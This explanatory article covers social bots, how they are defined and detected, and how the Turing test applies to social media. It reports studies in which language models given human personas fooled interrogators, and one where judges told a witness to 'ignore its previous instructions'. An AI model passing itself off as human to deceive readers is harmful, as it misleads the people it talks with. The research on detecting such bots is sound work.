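# Social bots and the Turing test on social media: telling automated accounts from people

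## What is a social bot?

A social bot is a social media account that software controls, wholly or in part, to produce content and interact with people. Some announce headlines or earthquakes. Others pose as ordinary users to sell something, inflate a celebrity's following or make a political opinion look more common than it is. Nobody has a reliable count of social bots, and estimates vary widely.

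Researchers have no universal definition of a social bot, as Ng (2025) acknowledges in *What is a Social Media Bot?*, and they disagree mostly about whether it must pretend to be human. Ferrara, Varol and colleagues (2015), in *The Rise of Social Bots*, defined it as an algorithm that automatically produces content and interacts with humans on social media while trying to emulate them and possibly change their behavior. Later writers often quote or amend this definition. Stieglitz, Brachten and colleagues (2017), in *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?*, reviewed 103 papers and concluded that "social" should refer to imitating humans. By their definition, a program that sends thousands of near-identical advertisements is a bot, but hardly a social one. Some security researchers also require an adversary who owns or has hijacked the account.

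Other definitions are broader. Grimme, Preuss and colleagues (2017), in *Social Bots*, include any automatic or semi-automatic agent that communicates for some purpose in online media. This includes Apple's Siri but excludes programs that silently correct typing errors on Wikipedia. *Exploring social bots* (2024) adopts a definition that requires only that an account be "automated enough" to produce content or interact, without specifying how much automation is enough.

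A wide definition, unlike one that requires imitation or malice, lets an investigator establish that software runs an account and then ask separately whether the account deceives or harms anyone. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022), a paper critical of the field, accepts that automated Twitter accounts exist but denies that anyone has produced a credible example of a malicious one. A reader whose definition required malice would take the paper to deny that social bots exist at all.

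### What a social bot is not

A customer-service chatbot converses with one customer at a time, usually in a help window or messaging app and often under a label that identifies it as a program. Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018), in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, distinguish it from social bots, which communicate mainly through public posts, while Grimme and colleagues count it as a social bot. Checking whether the program runs a social media account settles most cases. A program that answers complaints through a bank's Twitter account is a social bot, usually a harmless one, but a program in the bank's help window is not, because it has no such account.

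A sybil is one of many fake accounts that a single operator controls. The word comes from network security and refers to who controls the accounts, so a person running thirty accounts by hand on thirty phones has thirty sybils. In practice, operators of many accounts tend to automate them, and Stieglitz and colleagues found writers using "sybil" and "bot" interchangeably.

A cyborg account is a social bot that a person and software run together. *Who is Tweeting on Twitter* (Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues, 2010) describes it as either a bot-assisted human or a human-assisted bot. Its typical example is a company account that posts a news feed automatically while an employee occasionally answers customers. In the paper's sample, cyborg accounts posted more than either people or pure bots.

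A troll, in the political sense, is a person who posts under a false identity, often for pay. The best-known employer of trolls was the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company outside St Petersburg that reportedly housed hundreds of paid bloggers. Gorwa and Guilbeault observe that American and British journalists used "Russian trolls" and "Russian bots" interchangeably. The difference matters because trolls and bots have to be stopped in different ways. If a platform restricts its API, the interface through which programs read and post without opening the web page, it will hamper many bots but not the paid bloggers.

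The last case is a person who posts text that an AI system drafted. This account is human because a person reads the text, chooses it and posts it, even if little or none of the wording is their own.

### Three hard cases

Whether an account that publishes a city's weather forecast every morning is a social bot depends on the definition. Stieglitz and colleagues would class it as a benign bot that imitates people little or not at all, and therefore not as a social bot. Grimme and colleagues would count it, because they accept one-way communication. Ferrara and colleagues are less consistent, since they list simple news feeds among benign social bots although a feed does not try to emulate anyone. If a social bot must both produce content and interact, a feed that only broadcasts fails the second requirement. An account that replies with the local forecast whenever somebody mentions a city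 would meet both, and Grimme and colleagues give this as an example of a very simple bot.

A shopkeeper might write ten posts on Sunday and schedule them for the week. Gorwa and Guilbeault ask whether such a person is a cyborg and find no settled answer, because there is no agreed threshold of automation. The shopkeeper is best treated as an ordinary human user, since the software only delivers what a person wrote. The term "cyborg" applies once the software also supplies the content. Chu and colleagues, for example, counted as cyborgs people who set a program to post blog updates or news feeds in their absence. A detector, meaning software that scores how likely an account is to be automated, may still flag the shopkeeper. Regular posting times were one of the signs that Chu and colleagues' system used.

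A person who pastes in AI replies is human under any definition based on who operates the account. If the same AI system had the login and posted unsupervised, the account would be a language-model bot, even though readers would see the same words. A person who approves hundreds of drafts without reading them falls between these cases. "Cyborg" is probably the right word for that account, but the threshold is as unsettled here as it is for scheduling.

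### Automated, machine-written, deceptive

Arguments about whether some account "is a bot" often run together three questions: whether software operates the account, whether a machine wrote the text, and whether the account deceives people about who or what stands behind it. The answers can differ:

- A newspaper account that posts each new headline by itself is automated, yet journalists wrote the words and the account misleads nobody.
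- A student who answers a stranger with a paragraph from a chatbot posts machine-written text from an account that no software runs.
- A paid blogger at the Internet Research Agency, typing under a fabricated profile, deceived readers without automation or machine-written text.

Evidence on one question therefore does little to answer the others. A detector of machine-written prose would flag the student but not the blogger, and a detector of automated posting would flag the newspaper.

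Many bots deceive no one. They post news, sports results, traffic reports and earthquake warnings, and they answer customers' questions. Researchers have used them to recruit volunteers, and in one project bots asked experts to name women who lacked a Wikipedia entry. Others exist to be funny, and often state in their profiles that they are bots. *The dual personas of social media bots* (Ng and Carley, 2025) distinguishes fifteen bot personas and stresses that people use bots for both good and bad purposes. Bots built with good intentions can still do harm. After the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, according to Ferrara and colleagues, false accusations spread on Twitter mostly because bots reposted them automatically without checking the facts.

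### From ELIZA to language models

Nearly every history of social bots traces them back to ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s, some years after Alan Turing proposed judging machines by whether they could pass for human in typed conversation. ELIZA found keywords in what a person typed and replied with scripted phrases in the style of a psychotherapist. Some people took it for a real psychotherapist. But it talked with only one person at a time, and only with people who had chosen to use it.

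Twitter, which opened in 2006 and is now called X, gave such programs an audience. The company published an open API and encouraged developers to automate. As Chu and colleagues noted, new users only had to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle of distorted characters, at registration. After that, a program could do most of what a person could. Early bots mainly posted, and the large volume of their posts made them easy to spot.

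Lee, Eoff and Caverlee (2011) made the best-known early attempt to catch social bots in bulk. For *Seven Months with the Devils*, they set up 60 Twitter accounts as "honeypots", decoys that existed only to record who approached them. According to a magazine report, *phony twitter profiles aim to outwit spammers*, the decoys posted items from a collection of 120,000 real tweets, so each post made sense but the sequence did not. The team reasoned that a normal user would have no cause to follow or message such an account. Ferrara and colleagues later described the posts as gibberish that would interest no human, though they were not strictly gibberish. Between December 30, 2009 and August 2, 2010, the decoys attracted 36,043 users, of whom the team kept 23,869 for analysis.

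*Combating Threats to the Quality of Information in Social Systems* (Lee, 2013) describes the 23,869 trapped accounts in more detail. Twitter suspended 5,562 of them, on average 18 days after the trap caught them. Lee grouped the rest by similarity, examined the groups by hand, and found four types: accounts that repeated nearly identical posts, accounts that did the same but added strangers' usernames, accounts that mixed advertising with pleasantries, and accounts that built up a following before spamming it.

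Ferrara and colleagues report that inspection confirmed these followers to be social bots. Lee's dissertation more cautiously calls them "content polluters", which describes what they did and leaves open whether software or a person did it. In a smaller test on Twitter, about a fifth of the accounts that Lee's classifier flagged as spammers posted automatically through the API. Only about sixty accounts were flagged, so the fraction is rough, but it is a reason to doubt that every account in the trap was a bot. The change of name mattered because *Bot or Not?*, a public detector that appeared in 2014, used data from this trap as its examples of bots.

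Bots meanwhile grew more elaborate. Ferrara and colleagues describe accounts that filled their profiles with material from the web and were active at the hours people usually are. Grimme and colleagues, who ran 30 bots on Twitter, wrote that a convincing bot needed believable text, a human-looking record of activity and a network of followers. Software could produce the activity record by pausing for sleep and varying its timing, and it could gain followers by following people who tended to follow back. Generating believable text was still an unsolved problem, so in 2017 Grimme and colleagues advised letting software handle the behavior and having people do the writing.

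Large language models, which learn to produce fluent text by training on enormous amounts of it, removed that obstacle. A language-model bot sends the model a post to answer, along with instructions about the character to play, and publishes the model's reply, so no person needs to write it.

### Measuring a detector's mistakes

Any method for telling bots from people, whether software or a human judge, can mistake a person for a bot or a bot for a person, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often each happens. Lee's dissertation gives actual counts. After the trap closed, Lee trained a detector on 22,223 content polluters and 19,276 users presumed legitimate, and always tested it on accounts held back from training.

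| | Detector flagged | Detector passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content polluters | 21,922 | 301 | 22,223 |
| Legitimate users | 354 | 18,922 | 19,276 |

The detector correctly flagged 21,922 polluters (true positives) and wrongly flagged 354 legitimate users (false positives). Ferrara and colleagues call false positives the worst errors, because a platform would rather miss a bot than suspend a real customer. Precision, the share of flagged accounts that were polluters, is 21,922 out of 22,276, or 98.4 percent. Recall, the share of polluters that the detector flagged, is 21,922 out of 22,223, or 98.6 percent.

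All these figures assume that the labels in the left-hand column, which researchers call ground truth, are correct. That term somewhat overstates their reliability. Lee drew the legitimate users at random from Twitter and kept those that were still active and unsuspended after three months, so some of them may be polluters.

The base rate is the share of accounts in a population that are bots, or in this case polluters. In Lee's data it was 54 percent, far higher than one would expect in most places. Suppose it were 1 percent and the detector made errors at the same rates as before. Among 100,000 accounts there would be 1,000 polluters, and the detector would catch about 986 of them. It would also flag 1.8 percent of the 99,000 legitimate users, about 1,818 people. Precision would drop to 35 percent, so roughly two of every three flagged accounts would belong to legitimate users.

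Most detectors give each account a score, and someone has to choose the cutoff above which an account counts as a bot. A higher cutoff mislabels fewer humans but misses more bots. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates the scores without fixing a cutoff. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen human, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Lee's detector reached an AUROC of 0.998.

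AUROC compares one bot with one human at a time, so it does not depend on how many of each there are. Lee's detector would still score 0.998 in the population where two thirds of the accounts it labeled as bots were human. AUROC is easy to mistake for the share of correct verdicts. Ferrara and colleagues reported a "detection accuracy above 95%" for *Bot or Not?* that was in fact an AUROC.

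## How did the Turing test carry over to social media?

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to discuss, with a game. An interrogator in a separate room questions a man and a woman, known only as X and Y, to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Both type their answers, ideally over a teleprinter, so that their voices don't reveal who is who. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. The machine does well if the interrogator is wrong as often as when the man played.

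In most later versions of the Turing test, which are simpler, a person and a machine both claim to be human and the interrogator tries to pick the person. Turing moved in that direction himself later in his paper, when he gave the second player's part to a man.

The interrogator may ask about anything. In Turing's sample exchange, the machine declines to write a sonnet, solves a chess problem after 15 seconds, and takes about half a minute to add 34957 to 70764. Its answer, 105621, is wrong by a hundred. Turing doesn't remark on the error, but he wrote the pause into the script, and an instant answer would have exposed the machine. So even in 1950 a convincing imitation involved timing as well as words.

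Turing also predicted that by about 2000, computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. He did not offer the 70 percent figure as a pass mark.

### What platforms changed

*The Rise of Social Bots*, which circulated as a preprint from 2014, begins with the Turing test and makes two claims about how social media changed it. In the abstract, Ferrara and colleagues write that limited attention and technology constrain what humans can express, while people have plenty of incentives to build software that mimics them. The article adds that platforms "raise the bar" because a bot now has to imitate a network of contacts, a daily rhythm of activity, the way posts spread, and the expression of sentiment,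 as well as conversation. The version that Ferrara, Varol and colleagues (2016) published in *Communications of the ACM* keeps the passage about the bar but omits that abstract.

Social media can make it both easier and harder for a program to pass as a person, because different judges look at different things. If people on a platform mostly write a line or two and repost, a program has very little to copy, and imitation gets easier. If a bot also needs plausible friends and sleeping hours, imitation gets harder. Somebody scrolling past a single reply sees only the words, but a detector with months of records also sees the contacts and timing. It is mainly this second kind of judge that has become harder to fool.

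For decades, the Loebner Prize, a contest for conversational software, was one of the few rewards for building a program that could pass as human. Ferrara and colleagues point out that social media also offers economic and political rewards, including a market in fake followers.

### The two situations compared

| | Turing's game | A bot on social media |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges? | One interrogator | Any reader who comes across it, and sometimes a detector |
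| Does the judge know a test is on? | Yes, and knows that one of the two players is a machine | Usually not, and the share of bots is unknown |
| Can the judge ask questions? | Yes, on any subject | Yes in principle, by replying or sending a message |
| Is there a human to compare with? | Yes, answering the same interrogator | Plenty of other accounts, none of them certified human |
| How long does it last? | Five minutes, in Turing's forecast | A glance at one post, or years of an account's history |
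| What counts as passing? | The interrogator errs as often as when a man plays | Nothing agreed; in practice, nobody objects |

The difference in suspicion seems to me to matter most. Turing's interrogator knows from the start that one of the players is a machine, and the machine has to get through five minutes of questions from somebody trying to catch it. A person reading a feed has usually come for news or gossip and has not asked whether the author of a reply is human, so a bot can pass because nobody examines it. Ferrara and colleagues say that bots interact with people "often unnoticed", which means that those people make no judgment about whether the account is human.

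Social media users don't give verdicts on whether an account is human, so researchers have to measure a bot's success by what people do. Ferrara and colleagues report an experiment in which bots infiltrated Facebook. More than 20 percent of legitimate users accepted friend requests indiscriminately, and more than 60 percent accepted them from accounts that shared at least one contact with them. Accepting a request is weak evidence that someone judged the account to be human, since many users may never have considered whether it was. But a shared contact, which a player in Turing's game doesn't have, evidently made people much more likely to accept.

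### Is this still a Turing test?

Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, call interaction the defining feature of Turing's game, in which the judge can adapt the questions and the machine has to keep up its act under pressure. On that view, a bot that goes unnoticed on social media has not passed the test unless someone has questioned it. A program that only reposts headlines might go unnoticed for years, but it would fail Turing's game at the first question.

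Researchers have used the name "Turing test" loosely for some time. Ferrara and colleagues describe an "Online Social Turing Test" platform on which Wang and colleagues asked hired workers to pick out fake accounts on Facebook and Renren, a Chinese social network. The workers knew they were judging accounts, but they relied only on the profiles and asked no questions. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* notes that people often call even CAPTCHAs a "reverse Turing Test" because a machine does the judging.

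Cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen offer a better reason than custom for applying the Turing test to social media. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), they argue that the test fundamentally measures substitutability, meaning whether a system can stand in for a real person without the other party noticing. A bot in a feed stands in for a person in this sense. They add that the test measures human judgment at least as much as it measures machines.

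The Turing test carried over to social media as the practical question of whether people can tell if an account is automated. In the original test, a determined interrogator questions the machine, so failing to identify it is evidence about the machine's abilities. A reader who scrolls past a bot hasn't questioned it, so the failure mostly reflects how people read and how feeds present posts, and it doesn't show that the bot can think. Readers can still question an account, so it also matters how well they identify bots when they do.

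### When judges pay attention

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), interrogators chatted with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen that looked like a messaging app, and then said which was the person. *PNAS* published the work in 2026 with an additional study. Messages could run to 300 characters, conversations stopped after five minutes, and a short delay before each machine reply kept its speed from giving it away. The 284 participants were undergraduates at UC San Diego and people recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each played four rounds as interrogator and four as the human witness, who tries to convince the interrogator that they are the human. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, interrogators knew that one partner was a human and the other an AI.

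The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and the 1960s program ELIZA. Some versions of the language models received only some background on the game and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

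| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

Guessing at random would give a win rate of 50 percent. LLaMa with a persona was close to that, and GPT-4.5 with a persona was well above it. Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human instead of the real person in nearly three games out of four. Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of what people and AI systems are like, and a machine can fit their idea of a person better than a real person does. Some of ELIZA's wins had a similar cause. One interrogator chose it because they thought an AI would not "be so rude".

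Turing forecast that interrogators would be right no more than 70 percent of the time, a less demanding standard than reducing them to guessing. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa met it even without a persona, about a quarter of a century late, with interrogators right 64 and 62 percent of the time, respectively.

The drop without a persona probably helps little on social media, where the operator of a language-model bot supplies a character anyway and can try several and keep the best. Jones and Bergen chose their persona in a similar way, after an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models. The result suggests that a bot will be easier to catch if its operator doesn't bother to give it a persona.

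Interrogators mostly made small talk, and only 12 percent of games included the knowledge and reasoning questions Turing had imagined. The most accurate interrogators typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. Few tried this, and Jones and Bergen can't tell whether the tricks worked or whether better judges used them. The undergraduates did better than the Prolific group against every machine, perhaps because they could ask a fellow student about slang or lunch spots on campus. Social media users usually have no such common ground with a stranger who replies to a post.

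Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 Prolific participants and fifteen-minute games. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so they used its successor, GPT-5, with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59 percent of its games, LLaMa 56 percent and ELIZA 17 percent. Since both the model and the time changed, the drop from GPT-4.5's 73 percent to GPT-5's 59 is weak evidence that longer questioning helps. LLaMa allows a fairer comparison. Its win rate among Prolific participants fell from 65 to 56 percent, but with about 150 games in each experiment, that difference could be due to chance. Even if the extra time helped, interrogators still did no better than guessing against GPT-5 or LLaMa.

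So inattention is only part of the reason that bots pass. These judges were alert and had a real person to compare with, but they still could not identify the machine. Unlike social media users, however, they could not look through the witnesses' past activity.

### A group version

Conversation on social media often involves several people at once. Di Maio and colleagues built an online "hotel" where 17 people and 19 AI agents, identified only as A to D, met in rooms of four. They talked for three minutes about nothing in particular, and then each said who in the room was human. Nobody knew how many humans to expect, which makes this test closer to a social media feed than Jones and Bergen's in that respect.

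The human judges scored 72 percent for accuracy. The AI agents scored 47 percent and tended to label everyone human. The human score is hard to interpret. Di Maio and colleagues say that an answer counted as correct only if it named all the humans in the room and nobody else, which a random guess would do one time in eight. Yet they also report that only half of the participants whom the human judges labeled human really were. If the 72 percent is instead the share of individual labels that were correct, the judges did no better than if they had labeled everyone a machine, because each wrong "human" label offset a correct one.

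The experiment also used four small, freely downloadable models that were weaker than GPT-4.5. Their messages were more than three times as long as the people's, which averaged about five words, and had half as many spelling mistakes. Because there were only 17 people and the models wrote so much more than they did, the experiment is better evidence that a group test can be run than of how well people do in one.

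### People posing as machines

Ferrara and colleagues ended their article by calling for bots and humans to be able to recognize each other, and cited an episode in which Bank of America joined a conversation between two bots. Turing had briefly considered the reverse of his test, in which a person imitates a machine. He thought the person "would clearly make a very poor showing" because slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give them away at once.

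On Moltbook, a forum resembling Reddit that opened in January 2026, people could play Turing's game in reverse by posing as machines. Only AI agents, programs built on language models that can act on a user's behalf, were supposed to post there, and their posts about consciousness and a new religion soon became news. But the security company Wiz found that the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, a person could post as an agent with a simple web request, and about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents. Turing expected a person posing as a machine to do badly because slow, inaccurate arithmetic would give them away, but no interrogator on Moltbook was setting sums, and a person could have a chatbot write the post.

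There is fairly good evidence that some people posed as agents. Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, reported for the Associated Press that some people appeared to be role-playing as AI. Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes *MIT Technology Review* as reporting that many of the viral comments came from people posing as bots. How many people did so is unknown.

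*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to estimate how many agents on Moltbook were acting without human intervention. Agents on the site wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left to itself should post at regular intervals. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 percent posted regularly enough to look autonomous, and 54.8 percent posted irregularly enough to suggest that a person was stepping in. Li also traced six viral topics and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

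However, an account that posts irregularly may not be a person posing as an AI agent. Its owner may have told the agent when to post and let it write the text, which would make it a cyborg account. Evidence for the timing method is also mixed. After a 44-hour shutdown, when owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, irregular accounts came back first, as Li expected. But promotional language and other signs of human involvement in the posts showed no relation to timing. Li takes this to mean that the two signals capture different kinds of human influence, but it could equally mean that one of them is a poor measure of it.

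## How well can people spot bots when they try?

Jones and Bergen's interrogators could ask their partners anything but could not look up their partners' past activity. Someone who suspects an account on a real platform can usually read its profile and old posts and see its photographs, but has no conversation to go on. Researchers have tested people in that position since 2012. The judges did well against crude fakes and badly against better ones, and in most of the tests their most common mistake was to take a fake or a machine for a real person.

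### Judging whole profiles

*Social Turing Tests* (Wang, Mohanlal and colleagues, 2012) reports the "Online Social Turing Test" on Facebook and Renren that Ferrara and colleagues described. People looked through each profile's basic information, wall posts and photographs, then labeled it fake or genuine. Some judges were computer science professors and graduate students, whom the paper calls experts. Others were communication students or workers hired online for about a cent a profile. Everyone saw roughly equal numbers of fake and genuine profiles. The fakes were sybils, and people may have run some of them by hand.

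Individual judges varied a great deal. Half of the Chinese experts labeled at least 90 percent of profiles correctly, while half of the Chinese hired workers managed 65 percent or less. In every group, judges missed fakes more often than they accused real users. Wang and colleagues then took a majority vote among all the judges in a group who had seen a profile, with these results:

| Judges | Profiles | Fakes missed | Genuine profiles flagged |
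|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese experts | Renren | 3% | 0% |
| Chinese hired workers | Renren | 63% | 0% |
| US experts | Facebook | 9.4% | 0% |
| US students | Facebook | 6.25% | 2% |
| US hired workers | Facebook | 18.7% | 2% |
| Indian experts | Facebook | 16% | 0% |
| Indian hired workers | Facebook | 50% | 0% |

The experts' scores may overstate how well they can spot fakes. To be sure that the Facebook profiles were fake, the team used only those that had photographs copied from elsewhere on the web and that disappeared from Facebook within six weeks. Facebook had probably already caught most of these, so the test may have left out the fakes that were hardest to detect.

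Five years later, Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017), in *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*, tested judges on harder cases. Their "social spambots" were Twitter accounts with stolen photographs, invented biographies and often thousands of followers. One group of nearly 1,000 posted a few harmless tweets a day, mostly quotations and songs, but retweeted every post by a candidate for mayor of Rome within minutes. The team mixed these accounts with older, cruder spambots and genuine users and had three hired workers label each account.

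The majority was right about 91 percent of the older spambots and 92 percent of the genuine accounts, but only 24 percent of the newer spambots. Screening partly explains the first two figures, since Cresci and colleagues kept only the 247 workers who had answered more than 70 percent of their test questions correctly, and those questions used older spambots and genuine accounts. Even these workers, who could reliably recognize the older bots, mostly failed to recognize the newer ones. The researchers had identified the newer bots by comparing accounts with one another, which the workers could not do.

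### Telling skill from suspicion

A judge who calls almost every account human will be right about the humans and wrong about the bots, whether or not the judge can tell them apart. The 24 percent could therefore mean that the workers saw no difference between the newer spambots and real people, or that they saw some difference but wanted a lot of evidence before calling an account a bot.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates these possibilities. It assumes that each account gives a judge an impression of how machine-like it is, and that these impressions form one bell curve for humans and another for machines. The judge says "machine" whenever an impression passes some cutoff. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centers of the two curves in standard deviations. If d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the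 judge can only guess. Two judges with the same d′ can have different cutoffs, in which case the more suspicious judge will call more accounts machines.

Two rates are enough to calculate both quantities. The hit rate, H, is the share of machine items that judges call machine, which is the same thing as recall. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of human items that they call machine. If z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it, then

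d′ = z(H) − z(F).

*I see moving people*, a study of how people detect walking figures in noisy animations, also uses the standard measure of where the cutoff lies, c = −½(z(H) + z(F)). Here, a positive c means that judges lean toward "human", and a negative c means that they lean toward "machine".

A November 2026 experiment provides convenient numbers. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, took six real LinkedIn posts from before 2020 and had two AI models rewrite them. Each of 214 people read one original and three rewritten posts, rated how trustworthy they were, and then judged whether a human had written each one without AI. These were altered posts and not bots, since a person had drafted every one of them. Leaving out "don't know" answers, the judgments were:

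| | Readers said AI | Readers said human |
|---|---|---|
| AI-altered posts | 276 | 275 |
| Human-written posts | 48 | 144 |

The hit rate is 276 out of 551, or 50 percent, and the false-alarm rate is 48 out of 192, or 25 percent. Since z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.25) is about −0.67, d′ is close to 0.7. The criterion c is about 0.34, a moderate bias toward answering "human".

Joos and colleagues conclude that readers cannot detect the alteration, because they were right only 49 percent of the time. That figure counts every "don't know" as a mistake. Without those answers, accuracy was 56.5 percent, which is still a poor measure of ability because three quarters of the posts were altered. A reader who called every post AI would have been right 74 percent of the time. The readers' d′, which measures how well they distinguished altered posts from untouched ones regardless of any bias toward one answer,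 was 0.7, which is weak but better than chance. A reader with that sensitivity, shown an altered post and an untouched one side by side, would pick out the altered one about 68 percent of the time.

The same calculation changes the picture of Cresci and colleagues' workers:

| What people judged | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older spambots (Cresci and colleagues) | 91% | 8% | 2.8 | 0.0 |
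| Newer spambots (Cresci and colleagues) | 24% | 8% | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| AI-altered LinkedIn posts (Joos and colleagues) | 50% | 25% | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The workers caught half as many machines as the LinkedIn readers did, yet they were about equally good at telling machines from people. They noticed something about the newer spambots but rarely thought it was enough to call an account a bot. A single worker was probably a little worse at telling them apart than the figures in the table, because the first two rows describe majority votes.

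Other judges seem to have been almost unable to tell bots from people. Appling and Briscoe (2017), in *The Perception of Social Bots by Human and Machine*, showed 209 people Twitter profiles with ten tweets each, drawn from 39 bots and 39 other accounts. Participants were right 51 percent of the time and called only 22 percent of the accounts they saw bots. If they saw equal numbers of each type, they flagged about 23 percent of the bots and 21 percent of the other accounts. Software was right 73 percent of the time.

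### Recent tests

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and early 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-made text, images or voices from human ones. Accuracy ranged from 28 percent, for 20 instructors judging translations, to 100 percent, for two critics judging poetry. Ramos did not calculate an average because the studies differed too much for one to be meaningful. Eight of the 34 estimates were clearly above 50 percent, including all three for voices but only two of the 24 for text.

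That count somewhat exaggerates how badly people do. Ramos calculated the margin of error from the number of judges and ignored how many items each judge labeled, which overstates the uncertainty of small studies. By this method, even the two poetry critics' perfect score does not count as clearly above chance. Still, people were also close to guessing in several of the larger text studies. In the one most relevant to social bots, by Saucier and colleagues, 565 people judged whether accounts were bots or humans and performed at about chance level. In a test of *SimSpark* (2025), a program that simulates social media users, 25 students also struggled to tell ordinary simulated users from real ones, but the test was small and run by the program's developers, so it adds little evidence.

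Conversation does not seem to help people much in spotting bots. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put people into groups of three for a ten-minute text chat. Each group ranked survival equipment, discussed a dilemma about self-driving cars or invented a film plot. Some groups included one or two AI agents with ordinary first names. Afterwards, 786 participants, who had not been warned about AI, labeled each teammate "human", "AI" or "not sure".

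Participants in Yan and colleagues' study labeled 31.7 percent of the AI agents and 27.6 percent of the humans as AI. Their sensitivity was 0.117, with a margin of error from just below zero to about 0.26, so they had little or no ability to tell the two apart. Yan and colleagues also report that all participants were similarly poor at this and that ability was unrelated to knowledge about AI. These findings are less certain, because each participant judged only two teammates, too few to measure individual ability.

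Software could tell AI teammates from people by measuring each teammate's vocabulary, tone and timing in the chats. It reached an AUROC of 0.983, and in groups with one AI it picked the right teammate 95 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. The AI teammates used a more varied vocabulary, a more positive tone and fewer small grammatical words, such as "the" and "of", than the human ones.

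Participants misjudged which signs pointed to an AI agent. They suspected teammates who replied quickly, although quick replies did not distinguish the agents from people. They also took a conversational style as a sign that a teammate was human, when the agents were more conversational than the people. The comparison with the software is somewhat unfair to the participants, because the software learned from labeled examples of these agents and the participants had none. An agent with different instructions might also leave different traces.

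La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, tested people in conditions closer to ordinary social media use. Participants agreed to spend at least half an hour a day for five days on a Twitter-like platform, where 80 bots promoted views on subjects such as a wealth tax and the safety of genetically modified food. At the end of each day, participants reported the accounts they suspected of being bots. The team recruited 225 people, but only 86 took an active part.

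The study scores judges by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, so it is high only when both are high.

| Participants | Number | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 35 or over | 25 | 0.570 |
| Under 35 | 61 | 0.344 |
| Native English speakers | 49 | 0.516 |
| Other speakers | 37 | 0.153 |
| Bachelor's degree or less | 14 | 0.542 |
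| Master's degree or more | 72 | 0.068 |
| Men | 65 | 0.454 |
| Women | 21 | 0.435 |

The differences by age, language and education were statistically significant, but the difference between men and women was not. Habitual users of Twitter or Reddit did not do reliably better than others.

This result doesn't show that education makes people worse at spotting bots. The team hired its participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and 84 percent of the recruits were men, 71 percent were aged 25 to 34, and 97 percent had a bachelor's or master's degree. The less educated group had only 14 members. The scores also can't all be averages over people, because the two education groups would then average about 0.15 across the 86 participants, while the men and women would average about 0.45. Each score was probably calculated from all of a group's reports together, in which case a few people who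 filed many reports could have determined it. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that hired workers with more education missed fewer fakes.

### Training and confidence

Practice without feedback does not appear to teach people much. La Gatta and colleagues never told participants whether their reports were right, and performance stayed flat from the second day to the fifth. Participants who directed more of their likes and follows at bots spotted bots better. La Gatta and colleagues interpret this as learning through contact, but in that case these participants' scores should have risen during the week. They may instead have been paying more attention to the accounts around them.

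Training looks more promising. La Gatta and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lees and colleagues in which a quiz called Spot the Troll made players more accurate at telling real accounts from inauthentic ones. Researchers have also tried training people to recognize AI-made faces. Without training, people can do worse than chance. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, ordinary participants identified about 30 percent of the artificial faces and had a d′ of nearly −0.5, meaning that they were more likely to label real faces artificial than to recognize artificial ones. People with an exceptional memory for faces identified 41 percent, but their d′ was about zero, which is no better than chance. In a 2025 experiment, Chen and colleagues compared three kinds of training on AI-made faces, and all three improved accuracy and confidence.

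Whether training would work for bots probably depends on what it teaches. Yan and colleagues' participants already had rules of thumb, but bad ones. Training could replace them with better ones, but the signs it taught might stop working when bots are made differently, as Cresci and colleagues' workers found. Some of the best evidence may also be hard for a person to use. For example, software can count small grammatical words over ten minutes of chat much more easily than someone taking part in it can.

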